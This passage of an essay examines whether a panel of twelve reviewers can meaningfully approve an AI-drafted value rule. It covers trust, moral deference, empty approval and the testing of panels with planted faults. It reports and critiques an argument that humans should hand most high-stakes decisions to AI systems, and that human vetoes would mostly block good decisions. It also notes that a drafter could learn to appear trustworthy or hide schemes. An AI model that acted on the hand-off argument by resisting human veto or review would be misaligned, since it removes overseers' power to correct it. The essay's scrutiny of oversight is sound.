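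In practice, donors seem to rely heavily on the people and institutions who ask. Researchers interviewed 24 members of Generation Scotland, a long-running biobank, for *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*. Twenty-two remembered few details of the consent process, but they were sure it must have been adequate, because otherwise they would not have agreed. *All you Need is Trust?* describes people in the Colombo district of Sri Lanka who knew they did not fully understand a genetic study but consented because they trusted the person asking.

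Members of the public seem to accept broad consent as valid, though less strongly than specific consent. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, a 2026 experiment, participants read a short story about a woman called Jane and rated how strongly they agreed that her consent was valid, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.49 when Jane had received specific information about the research, 5.79 when the information was broad, and 4.87 when she had received none, which is still above the midpoint of 4. The participants had nothing at stake, so their ratings are a poor guide to how the public would react to a real vote.

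Broad consent might suit Clause 7 better than consent to its text. Reviewers could approve the clause for certain kinds of decision, such as flood defences and public debt, on condition that a committee examined each use. The committee would not need to follow the notation if it could judge the recommendation. Its members could ask whether a particular sea wall is worth building, and people have long had to decide such questions. This would supply part of the institutional protection that Steinberg thinks can make consent valid under radical ignorance. But it would work badly for thousands of small decisions a day that are harmless individually and together move resources from one generation to another.

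### Which rights people can give up

Voters in a democracy hand many decisions to representatives, but they can't give up the right to vote. The encyclopedia entry suggests a similar division in medicine, where patients may be able to waive many rights to disclosure but not the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion. It notes that we lack a theory of which rights can be waived and which can't.

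One plausible explanation is that the right to revoke consent lets people correct mistakes. A patient who declines to hear about the risks can ask about them tomorrow. But if she gives up the right to revoke, she can no longer undo her other bad decisions, including trusting the wrong doctor. The principle of non-domination supports the same conclusion. On either view, the right to revoke matters more as a person waives more of her other rights.

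A health worker's expertise may also affect what a patient can waive, though the direction isn't obvious. If the health worker knows far more than the patient, the patient has more reason to let them decide but is less likely to notice if they decide badly.

The twelve could therefore reasonably give up their claim to a full explanation of Clause 7, but they should keep the power to repeal it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

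There is a respectable argument for basing consent on trust. Kongsholm and Kappel (2017), in *Is consent based on trust morally inferior to consent based on information?*, note that many research participants do not use the information they receive and consent because they trust the researcher. They conclude that such consent is not morally inferior, because it protects and promotes autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation as well as consent based on information does.

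The research ethicist Pär Segerdahl agrees, but doubts that trust-based consent is a separate kind of consent. In *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, he argues that telling people about a study is one way researchers show they deserve trust. A participant may then reply that she trusts them and doesn't need to know more, but she would have less reason to say so if nobody had offered her any information.

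Matthew Cote, a physician who commented on Segerdahl's post, raised a harder problem. Patients trust their doctors because they assume that a doctor seeks only their good. In a trial, the doctor doesn't know whether the new treatment is better than the old one, and she needs participants to finish her project. Patients who still trust her as they would in the clinic are relying on a false assumption. *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* (Ludewigs, Narchi and colleagues, 2022) bases its account of informed consent on the idea that a doctor is a fiduciary, someone bound to act for another's benefit. A drafter does not yet have a comparable duty to its reviewers. People who have received good medical and legal answers from an AI system for years may also trust it on Clause 7, where the developer wants a particular answer from them.

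Burgess (2025), in *Reconstituting informed consent to be relational*, argues that consent should emphasise trustworthiness over comprehension. He thinks people first judge how much effort a decision deserves, largely before conscious thought, by combining how important it seems with how trustworthy the people and the setting appear. This seems to describe Gabriel accurately. It is also alarming for ratification, because a drafter trained on human approval could become very good at appearing trustworthy.

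Onora O'Neill has long stressed the difference between trust and trustworthiness. In her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust*, she argued that increasing trust is a poor aim, because people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. To do so, they need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Asking for consent is weak evidence of these qualities. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* lists consent, anonymisation, public engagement, openness and accountability as common ways health researchers try to show they deserve trust. A careless institution can adopt any of them.

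According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, a person who trusts an agent does not spell out or monitor everything the agent does, but it must be possible to make the agent's motives transparent to her. A developer fails this condition if its internal messages would make the panel withdraw its trust, even if nobody ever reads them.

### Advice that nobody on the panel can check

Reviewers who defer to the drafter could defend themselves like this:

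1. A person may act on advice she cannot check if she has independent evidence that the adviser is reliable and well-intentioned.
2. Questions of value allow such evidence.
3. The reviewers have it about the drafter.
4. So the reviewers may act on the drafter's advice and approve Clause 7.

The opening premise is hard to deny, since otherwise hardly anybody could take medicine. It is harder to say what counts as independent evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people say about their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

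The twelve panelists would learn little from the arguments. A novice can sometimes notice that one side never answers an objection, but AI systems already persuade people so well that a smooth answer is weak evidence of a sound argument. Agreement among experts is evidence only if they formed their opinions somewhat independently. If the developer ran ten copies of the drafter and all ten endorsed Clause 7, the panel would have roughly one opinion, because a flaw in training would affect every copy. No established profession can certify that a drafter of values is competent.

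Investigating interests is more promising because it requires no mathematics, only patience and access to records. The panel can find out who paid for the draft, what the developer would gain from it, and whether the drafter's recommendations shift when the developer's interests do.

Goldman's most useful suggestion is to judge experts by their past records. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can check whether an eclipse happens when she predicted it would. A drafter could earn trust in the same way by correctly forecasting harvests, epidemics and population growth. Clause 7 depends on such forecasts, so a good record would be evidence about part of the clause.

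A drafter's good record on one part of its work would be evidence only about that part. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a 2026 reply to critics in a debate on immunisation, holds that trustworthiness is always specific to a domain, so a perfectly trustworthy parent may be an untrustworthy scientist. Its account also requires some shared values and responsiveness to the concerns of those who trust. A drafter that forecasts population to the nearest million may still care about the wrong things.

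### Deference on moral questions

Most of us would take a stranger's word on when the next train leaves, but we would find it odd if a man became a vegetarian because a reliable acquaintance told him that eating meat was wrong, without knowing why it was wrong. Sarah McGrath's 2009 paper *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* is about this contrast. Deference is "pure" if the person already has the relevant facts and takes someone else's word on the moral question alone.

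Alison Hills attributes the oddity to a lack of moral understanding. In a 2009 article she imagines Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so. Eleanor may have a true belief, perhaps even knowledge, but she cannot explain why eating meat is wrong or work out what follows for leather shoes. Hills thinks moral understanding matters because it helps people act well in new cases, act for the right reasons, and justify themselves to others. The last of these matters especially for the twelve. If someone asks why their grandchildren count for less than they do under Clause 7, a reviewer who deferred can only answer that the drafter said so.

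David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if I know your moral judgement on some question is more reliable than mine, I run a greater risk of wronging somebody by relying on my own. It would be self-indulgent to let others bear that risk so that I can keep my moral understanding. This argument is strongest for choices that affect other people, and Clause 7 affects almost everyone.

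Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) by pointing out that people often ask friends for moral advice. We think well of them for it, particularly if they suspect that their own interests are distorting their view. Reviewers of Clause 7 have such an interest, because the clause weighs people alive now, including them, against people not yet born. An adviser with no stake might see the matter more clearly.

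Neither defence removes the need to know who is reliable. McGrath has pointed out that morality lacks the independent checks we use elsewhere. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we can only check someone's moral judgements by using moral judgement. Sliwa's advisers avoid this problem partly because their moral outlook is close to ours and they can give us reasons. After talking to a good friend, people often see what they had overlooked, which gives them grounds to ask her again, but the twelve will never have that experience with Clause 7.

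So reviewers can get some evidence about an adviser on values, but it helps more in ruling out bad advisers than in finding the best one. The twelve could reasonably reject a drafter that changes its moral views to suit whoever asks, contradicts itself, or forgets whole groups of people. Several drafters might pass all these tests and still set different weights for the year 2500.

### The case for handing decisions to AI

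Some people think that AI systems will deserve this kind of deference, and that refusing it would be a disaster. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, made this case in June 2026 under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, he argues that humans should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He wants these systems to think hard about ethics and change their priorities when the arguments require it, rather than preserve present values.

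He expects AI systems to have three advantages. Developers can train them to be honest and compassionate, with no obvious limit, whereas evolution did not aim at making people good. They will also become much more intelligent, which will help with the very difficult decisions to come, such as how to divide the resources of space. And they will be fast enough to make decisions while technology is changing too quickly for human institutions.

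On his account, the stakes are large because most of the possible value of the future depends on a few hard moral questions. Totalism, for example, holds that a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If totalism is true, the best world according to a critical-level theory might achieve about 1 per cent of the possible value. If a critical-level theory is true, the best world according to totalism might be actively bad.

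Bentham's Bulldog ranks three futures. The best one follows the correct values, if there are any. In the next, AI systems work out a compromise among the moral theories that people would accept after reflection. In the worst, which he expects if humans stay in charge, nobody aims at any particular values. He guesses that each future is less than a tenth as valuable as the one above it, so the human-run future would be less than a hundredth as valuable as the best. He argues that advice from AI systems would not be enough, because people already ignore inconvenient moral arguments. He gives the suffering of wild animals as an example, and fears that people would neglect conscious digital minds in the same way on a far larger scale.

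He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity. Voters already give power to representatives, and he thinks the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. If digital minds come to outnumber people and deserve rights, leaving them out would disenfranchise far more beings than a hand-off would. People could also keep the solar system while AI systems made decisions about the rest of the universe. He responds to the fear that the results would be alien to human values by arguing that values will drift over long periods anyway unless somebody freezes them, and that we would be horrified if the ancient Egyptians had frozen theirs. He also thinks people have a reason to pursue what they would want after better reflection, much as someone has a reason not to drink a liquid that she doesn't know is poisoned.

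The argument is more careful than its conclusion may suggest, but it compares an AI system that turned out very well with humans as they usually are. Humans who deliberated patiently with good AI advice might do better than he expects, and his factors of ten are only guesses. Defenders of democracy dispute his claim that quality outweighs participation, so he cannot use it to persuade them.

His most direct argument against ratification is an analogy with chess. If an amateur could veto Magnus Carlsen's moves, Carlsen would play worse. Similarly, once AI judgement is better than ours, a human veto would mostly block good decisions. The analogy assumes we already know that Carlsen is the better player and is trying to win. If somebody might have paid him to lose, a veto could be worth having, provided the amateur could recognise a thrown game. The harm a veto does also depends on what happens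 next. In chess, each veto forces a worse move, whereas rejecting Clause 7 could leave a plain interim rule in place while people look for a better one.

### What would show that a drafter deserves trust

Bentham's Bulldog does not propose handing anything over yet, but he lists six conditions for doing so. These are a good checklist for the reviewers' case, and the last column of the table applies them to Clause 7.

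| Condition | What Bentham's Bulldog asks for | What the twelve could check |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden schemes, from its behaviour when it could have misbehaved or from study of its internal workings | Whether outsiders ran the tests, and what they found |
| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, and the ability to reach views that people do not already hold | Surveys of philosophers and benchmark results |
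| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values for good reasons | Whether anyone can repeal the clause |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Whether it gives the same answer to differently worded questions |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it would make | Its results on problems with known answers |
| Testing | A good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period of joint decisions with people | The record itself |

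The drafter of Clause 7 has not yet met these conditions, though a future drafter could do better. The twelve have its text, its summary and a warning, none of which is independent evidence of its reliability. Even Bentham's Bulldog, an advocate of the hand-off, says that today's models lack consistent preferences over time. On that view, the third premise fails for them.

Philosophical aptitude is the hardest condition to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that answer important moral questions correctly. He describes two ways we might gain confidence in such systems, one of which is an "escalating ladder". People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best systems would grade the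 next generation, and so on.

A failure at any round can undermine the whole ladder. If each of ten rounds had a 5 per cent chance of passing on a serious flaw, and later rounds never caught it, the chance of reaching the top without one would be about 60 per cent. Fin Moorhouse, hosting Adelstein on a Forethought podcast, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder may not converge, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled philosophers.

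The other method, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight they give to intuitions or to simplicity. Developers would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask it the questions whose answers cannot be checked. This is Goldman's eclipse test on a larger scale. But two systems could make identical predictions about everything and still disagree about values. One could discount future people by 1 per cent a year and the other by 0.1 per cent, and no observation would show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reaching the correct moral view may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning.

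Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* also warns that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, discusses whether we must understand how philosophy works before we can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the future. He also discusses the worry that their wisdom will lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If that happens, their successes in science will lead people to trust their wisdom more than they should.

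Reviewers also need to know whose judgement they would be adopting. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) distinguishes among AI systems that only have ethical effects, systems with ethical rules or aims built in, and artificial moral agents. A car that uses a utilitarian calculation to choose the least harmful crash belongs to the second group and remains morally passive. If the drafter is like the car, reviewers who defer to it are really deferring to its designers, and the panel should investigate those designers.

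### The circularity objection

Even if a drafter could meet all six conditions, a critic could ask what the vote is for. If people already know that the drafter is trustworthy, they have good reason to adopt its draft whatever the twelve reviewers say, so approval adds little. If people don't know this, the twelve don't know it either, and relying on their approval is unsafe.

Suppose that nine in ten of an AI's drafts are sound and one in ten is seriously flawed. If a panel always defers, the chance that a flawed draft takes effect is 10 per cent, the same as with no panel. If the panel instead rejects 80 per cent of flawed drafts and 5 per cent of sound ones, that chance falls to 2 per cent, but the chance that a draft is sound and still rejected is 4.5 per cent. A panel that rejects 5 per cent of all drafts, regardless of quality, lowers the chance of a flawed draft taking effect only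 to 9.5 per cent.

A panel therefore improves the outcome only if it is more likely to reject a flawed draft than a sound one. Reviewers who adopt the drafter's judgement can't do that, so the objection succeeds against them. It is weaker against reviewers who examine the adviser. They may find a hidden conflict of interest, a test that the developer left out, or an answer that changes with the wording of the question, and such problems could be more common when the draft is flawed.

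The objection also depends on everyone having the same information. A developer may have strong private evidence that its drafter is reliable, while the public has no reason to believe it. A panel with full access could inspect that evidence and report on it, much as an auditor reports on a company's accounts. Shareholders who rely on the auditor also defer, but to someone who doesn't work for the company and whose own reputation is at stake. However, the benefit comes from the inspection, and the panel could publish its findings without voting on whether to approve the values.

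### What approval could still add

The vote also lets reviewers refuse. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on disabled people's liberty, stresses that an objection has moral and legal force even if the objector could not have given valid consent. It uses a case of Dougherty's in which a patient and a medic share no language, so the patient cannot give valid consent even if there is goodwill on both sides. The medic must then justify treatment openly by the patient's interests and not claim to have permission. A developer in that position should say that it is adopting Clause 7 because it believes the clause is good for people, and that the reviewers did not object. This is less impressive than saying the reviewers consented, but it is true, and it lets critics ask for evidence that the clause is good for people.

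Approval can also set the terms on which people defer. The twelve cannot judge the weights in Clause 7, but they can judge whether to rely on the drafter for ten years, for which kinds of decision, and under which committee's oversight. Voters decide such things when they create a central bank. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* cites a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents agreed that asking for consent to every specific use of biological samples would increase their trust. Regular renewal votes might also increase trust, but they would give people a good reason for it only if renewal could fail.

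People can refuse or renew their approval only if they are still able to make decisions. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back to humans, and that we therefore shouldn't dismantle human decision-making institutions. Bentham's Bulldog similarly wants an early hand-off to include a legal process by which humans could take back control. A panel that met every year, read the system's records and sometimes voted no would keep such a process working, but it would have to practise on decisions its members understood.

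Instead of asking the twelve to approve Clause 7, a rule they can't understand, the developer could then ask them, "Is there enough independent evidence about this drafter to try its rule for ten years, within these limits?" The twelve might get the answer wrong, but they could understand the question, weigh the evidence for themselves and explain their vote to the people it affects.

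## Approval as an empty formality

Suppose the developer asks the twelve reviewers to vote on Clause 7 itself, and they all approve it. A week later somebody finds that the drafter attached the wrong file, an early version of the notation under which people in the year 2500 count for more than people alive today. No reviewer had noticed, and all twelve would have approved the right file just as readily.

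An approval is empty if the reviewers would have approved any draft they might realistically have received. The test has to be limited to realistic drafts because the twelve reviewers would surely reject one that called in plain English for killing half of humankind, so hardly any approval would be empty if every possible draft counted. The result can also differ between clauses, since the same panel may approve the clause on honesty because of its content and Clause 7 regardless of its content.

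A predictable approval need not be empty. If a drafter produces only excellent drafts, a careful panel will approve every one, but it would have rejected a bad one. An empty approval can also be valid. A man who lets his wife choose all their films has validly consented to tonight's, but his agreement is no evidence that the film is good. That hardly matters, since the choice affects only the two of them. But a vote on Clause 7 affects people who have given no permission, so its main value to them is as evidence that the clause is sound.

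### Terms that nobody reads

People probably give most of their empty approvals online. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 people to join it. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, and 74 per cent skipped it by choosing a quick way to join. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. People spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed these clauses.

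Those participants were undergraduates. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) describes a similar experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, who tend to report more concern about privacy. They did little better. About 78 per cent skipped the privacy policy, and 83 per cent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

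The participants believed they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so some may have thought their clicks would not matter. Testing whether their approval was empty would require a comparison group that saw the terms without the strange clauses, and neither experiment had one. Still, the demand for a kidney can have put off at most 17 per cent of the older group. In the first experiment, people who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, so some may have been responding to what they read. Only 2 per cent noticed the clauses but 7 per cent refused, so most of those who refused must have objected to something other than the first-born child.

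People read more when the text is short and in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an earlier experiment in which almost 80 per cent of participants who saw only a link and a checkbox ticked the box without opening the link, while those who saw the 451-word statement spent close to a minute on it. The reviewers of Clause 7 have a month, a short summary and a duty to read it, so they will do better than NameDrop's users. But if they read every line of the notation without understanding it, its content will affect their votes no more than if they had skipped it.

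Lawyers faced this problem long ago with paper contracts. According to *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn recognised in 1960 that customers don't assent to the particular clauses of a standard form. He thought the law should accept that they give a "blanket assent" to any terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. On this view, a woman who rents a car agrees to the rental and to whatever ordinary small print comes with it. Someone who clicks "I accept" declares at best, according to an authoritative 2024 summary of American consumer contract law, that "I know I am agreeing to something, but I don't know to what."

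Blanket assent is tolerable because courts can refuse to enforce some of the terms. Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, combine it with two doctrines that let judges reject boilerplate that is grossly unfair or that defeats a customer's reasonable expectations. No court would enforce a term requiring NameDrop's users to give up their kidneys.

The twelve could similarly give blanket assent to any weighting of the generations that is not unreasonable or indecent. But somebody would then have to decide, as a court does, whether a given weighting meets that standard. A judge can spot an indecent car rental contract because she can read it and has seen many decent ones. Whoever judged Clause 7 would need to understand the notation, and nobody has seen a decent rule of this kind in use.

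Some empty approvals are useful mainly to the party that collects them. Standard contracts often include liability waivers and clauses that keep customers out of court. Spector-Bagdady and London call the forms that hospital patients must accept on arrival "front-door consent", and consider it coerced and often unwitting. Nobody can learn what a patient wants from such a signature, but the hospital can produce it if she sues.

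Regulators have started to discount this kind of approval. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, gives the example of a manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of every job applicant whom software had marked red. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked the button. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that a meaningful reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The twelve reviewers would not meet this standard for Clause 7. The British rules concern decisions about individuals and would not govern a vote on values, but by the same reasoning the drafter alone would have decided on Clause 7.

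### How the law responds to failing consent

Levinson and Pozen argue that consent is failing across American law, from phone apps to plea bargains to treaties, and that lawmakers and reformers keep turning to the same four responses. The last column of the table applies each response to Clause 7.

| Response | Example in law | Main cost | Counterpart for Clause 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the standard | A click makes a binding contract | Consent stops protecting the people who give it | Count nine yes votes as consent, whatever the voters understood |
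| Do without consent | Rules that ban unfair terms outright | People lose choices, and the rule-makers may choose badly | Fix limits on an AI system's values and hold no vote |
| Strengthen the rules on consent | European data law requires specific, informed consent that people can withdraw | Gaps in power and knowledge remain | Improve the summaries and test the reviewers |
| Change the background conditions | Laws that support trade unions or curb dominant companies | Slow, and often dismissed as utopian | Give reviewers experts and bargaining power of their own |

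Lowering the standard is the most common response, and Levinson and Pozen give fair reasons for it. Even poor consent may reflect something of what people want, and better consent can be too burdensome to obtain. American criminal courts, for example, could not function as they do now without plea bargains, even though many defendants have little choice about accepting them. The second reason doesn't apply to ratification. Courts handle a vast number of cases, but the developer has one draft and twelve reviewers, and could spend a year finding out whether the reviewers' approval means anything.

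Levinson and Pozen think the case for relying on consent is weakest when consent serves mainly as a means to some other end and systematically fails to achieve it. For people other than the reviewers, consent to Clause 7 is mainly a means, because the reviewers cannot give permission for them and can only help to keep out a bad rule. Whether it systematically fails depends on how well the reviewers keep out bad rules, which somebody could measure.

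Levinson and Pozen prefer to change background conditions, but they warn that this trades one kind of consent for another. A union that collects compulsory fees gets its members a better deal but overrides those who would rather not pay. The reviewers could similarly hire their own mathematicians and refuse as a body to vote until the developer had answered their questions. A reviewer who was happy to vote at once would have to wait, but the panel's eventual approval would probably be worth more.

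### Asking a wiser version of the reviewers

If the twelve cannot judge Clause 7, the developer might ask what they would think if they could. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg considers a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which an extrapolated person, a wiser version of a real one, can veto the launch. The rule for getting from the real person to the wiser one is called an extrapolation procedure.

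Somebody has to choose the procedure for extrapolating a person into an improved version of her. Many procedures are possible, and Cederborg holds that none is objectively correct, so a cleverer AI could not find the right one. He sees little use in having ordinary people approve the procedure, because he doubts that any human understands extrapolation well enough to make an informed choice, and he sees no particular reason to think that one ever could. Asking an idealised version of the person would not solve this, because the developer would need an extrapolation procedure to produce her, and her approval would then depend on the choice she was supposed to check.

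Cederborg's main example concerns a man called Steve. The designers add a seemingly sensible safeguard, requiring the mind they end up with to approve of the procedure that produced it. Dave is a possible mind who approves of any procedure that results in Dave, so the safeguard strongly favours minds like his. Suppose that every reasonable extrapolation of Steve would reject a procedure that favours such minds. The safeguard then screens out all the reasonable Steves, and Dave ends up representing Steve because Steve dislikes minds like Dave. Steve doesn't protest because he doesn't understand the problem, Dave approves, and the AI has no reason to object because the procedure defines its goal.

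In another of his cases, the designers have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, and they extrapolate something that is not quite Steve. This mind understands everything, including the mistake. But it knows that it did not start out human, and it feels so uncomfortable about interfering with a human project that it would approve any values. Its approval is empty even though it understands the draft perfectly, because its answer doesn't depend on what it understands.

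The circularity is less of a problem when the real reviewer could learn what the idealised reviewer knows. If the drafter predicts that a particular reviewer would accept Clause 7 after a year of mathematics, the developer can pay for that year and then ask her. A run of correct predictions would be some evidence for the drafter's method. Nobody can make this check when the idealised reviewer knows more than a person could learn in a lifetime, as she would have to in order to understand a clause that no human could ever follow.

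### What a yes vote is worth

Suppose the reviewers are 70 per cent confident that the draft is good, and the panel then approves it. How much more confident they should be depends on how often such panels approve good drafts and how often they approve bad ones.

If 700 of a thousand drafts are good and 300 are bad, a panel that approves 95 per cent of the good drafts and 90 per cent of the bad ones will pass 665 good drafts and 270 bad ones. Of the drafts it passes, 71 per cent are good, compared with 70 per cent before the review, so its approval justifies only one percentage point more confidence that a draft is good. If the panel instead approves only 30 per cent of the bad drafts, it passes 90 of them, and 88 per cent of the drafts it passes are good.

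| Panel | Approves good drafts | Approves bad drafts | Confidence after a yes | Confidence after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Nearly empty | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Discriminating | 95% | 30% | 88% | 14% |

An observer who saw only one vote could not tell these panels apart, because each would most likely approve. The important measure is the ratio between the two approval rates.

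A rejection by a panel that hardly ever objects should lower confidence from 70 to 54 per cent, while its approval adds only one point. When such a panel does object, it has probably noticed something, and the objection is worth checking even if it hasn't.

These rates are invented, but an experiment on a simpler kind of approval gives an idea of what to expect. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who consulted it did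 25 percentage points better when it was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong.

Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment in which 359 people followed a chatbot's advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If a panel approved good and bad clauses at those rates, its approval would raise confidence that a clause is good from 70 per cent to 73 per cent. The experiment used quick puzzles with little at stake, so it is a poor model of a month's deliberation. But the participants could in principle have solved every puzzle themselves, and the twelve reviewers can't assess Clause 7 themselves.

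### Measuring approval of bad drafts

The developer could find out which kind of panel it has by running the planted-error test on the draft itself as well as on the summary, and counting how many comparable panels approve the faulty version. Ten fresh panels, each voting on a faulty draft, would be enough to tell a nearly empty panel from a discriminating one. If panels approve 90 per cent of bad drafts, the chance that six or fewer of the ten say yes is about 1 per cent. If panels approve 30 per cent, the chance that seven or more say yes is also about 1 per cent. Telling a nearly empty panel from a completely empty one would take more than 400 panels for each kind of draft, or over 10,000 reviewers, and would be of little use because approval from either is worth almost nothing.

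Organisations already run tests of this sort. The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to make sure its human reviewers' input is meaningful. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert. Reviewers who know that any draft may have a planted fault have a reason to check the real one properly.

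Planted faults have misled even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

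The drop is smaller among the experienced readers, which is a reason to include people who can read the notation on the panel. The opening run of correct suggestions is also a reason for caution. The twelve can check most of the draft, and if its plain clauses on honesty and privacy are all sensible, they will trust the drafter more by the time they reach Clause 7.

Feedback seems to help. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. Rejection of the chatbot's wrong advice rose from 20 to 42 per cent. If they still accepted right advice about 93 per cent of the time, a yes from such a panel would raise confidence that a draft is sound from 70 to 79 per cent. Reviewers could likewise practise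 on drafts with planted faults and find out after each vote what they had missed. The practice set must also include sound drafts, so that the rewards don't teach reviewers to reject everything.

The measured rate would still overstate how well the panel catches faults. A person has to understand a fault to plant it, so the test includes only faults that somebody can understand. A panel might catch seven in ten of those and none of the faults that a superhuman drafter could introduce, by accident or on purpose. Some planted changes may not be faults. For example, setting *r* at 1 per cent when the drafter proposed 0.1 per cent might be an improvement. A high score would therefore show only that the panel catches the kinds of mistake that people know how to make, though a low score would still show that approval is worthless.

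### Harms and uses of a formal step

An empty approval does harm when people take it for a real one. Suppose the developer is 70 per cent confident in the draft and will launch the system only if its confidence reaches 80 per cent. Approval from a panel that can barely tell good drafts from bad ones should raise that confidence to 71 per cent. If the developer believes the panel can tell them apart well, it will raise its confidence to 88 per cent and launch because of a vote that carried almost no information.

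The reviewers may make the mistake worse in good faith. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Cederborg compares a check on an AI's values to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but makes a driver less safe if he believes it protects him from every effect of a crash.

Approval also shifts blame to the wrong people. If Clause 7 turns out badly, the developer can point to the twelve reviewers' signatures, even though the reviewers had no way to find the fault and the developer may have had several. A developer who expects to have this excuse has less reason to look for faults beforehand. The reviewers can partly protect themselves by publishing, with the result, what they checked and what they could not, much as company auditors limit their opinions.

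However, a formal step can be worth having even if nobody on the panel understands the clause, because it creates a record. The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log what their reviewers decide, including any challenge to the automated decision, and what they considered. A log of the ratification would preserve the drafter's forecasts and the developer's promises, and in ten years people could compare them with what happened. The step also imposes a delay, during which an outside mathematician might read the published notation and find an error that the panel missed.

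The approval step can also record who is responsible for the decision. Somebody at the developer, preferably the chief executive, should sign a statement that she has seen the test results and accepts responsibility for the launch. She may understand Clause 7 no better than the reviewers do, but she can order more tests and can lose her job, so she has the power and the motive to ask awkward questions before signing.

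Finally, the panel gets a chance to refuse, which it can do without understanding the notation. Levinson and Pozen note that people may value consent partly as a ritual, and a ritual can also give people a chance to refuse. Wedding vows give each partner a last chance to leave, even though nobody needs the vows to find out whether the couple want to marry. The chance is worth little if reviewers are penalized for refusing, so a reviewer who votes no should keep her fee and her seat on the panel.

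Most of the harms come from calling the step consent, and the benefits would remain without that label. A developer that announced "Twelve people had a month to object, and none did" would keep the record, the delay, the signature and the chance to refuse. It would have a harder time blaming the twelve, and the public would have less reason to think that anyone on the panel had found Clause 7 sound.

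## Safeguards used when a person cannot consent

Doctors may not take a comatose patient's silence as permission. They follow rules about who decides for her, on what basis, and who can stop them. The twelve reviewers are conscious and intelligent, but their approval of Clause 7 can't serve as informed consent because they don't understand the clause. The rules for comatose patients may therefore be more useful to the developer than a better consent form.

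The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the usual order of safeguards. If the patient left instructions, doctors follow them. If she left none, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as she would have. Lawyers call this substituted judgement. If nobody can tell what she would have wanted, or if she never had the capacity to decide such things, the surrogate chooses what is in her best interests.

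### Instructions left in advance

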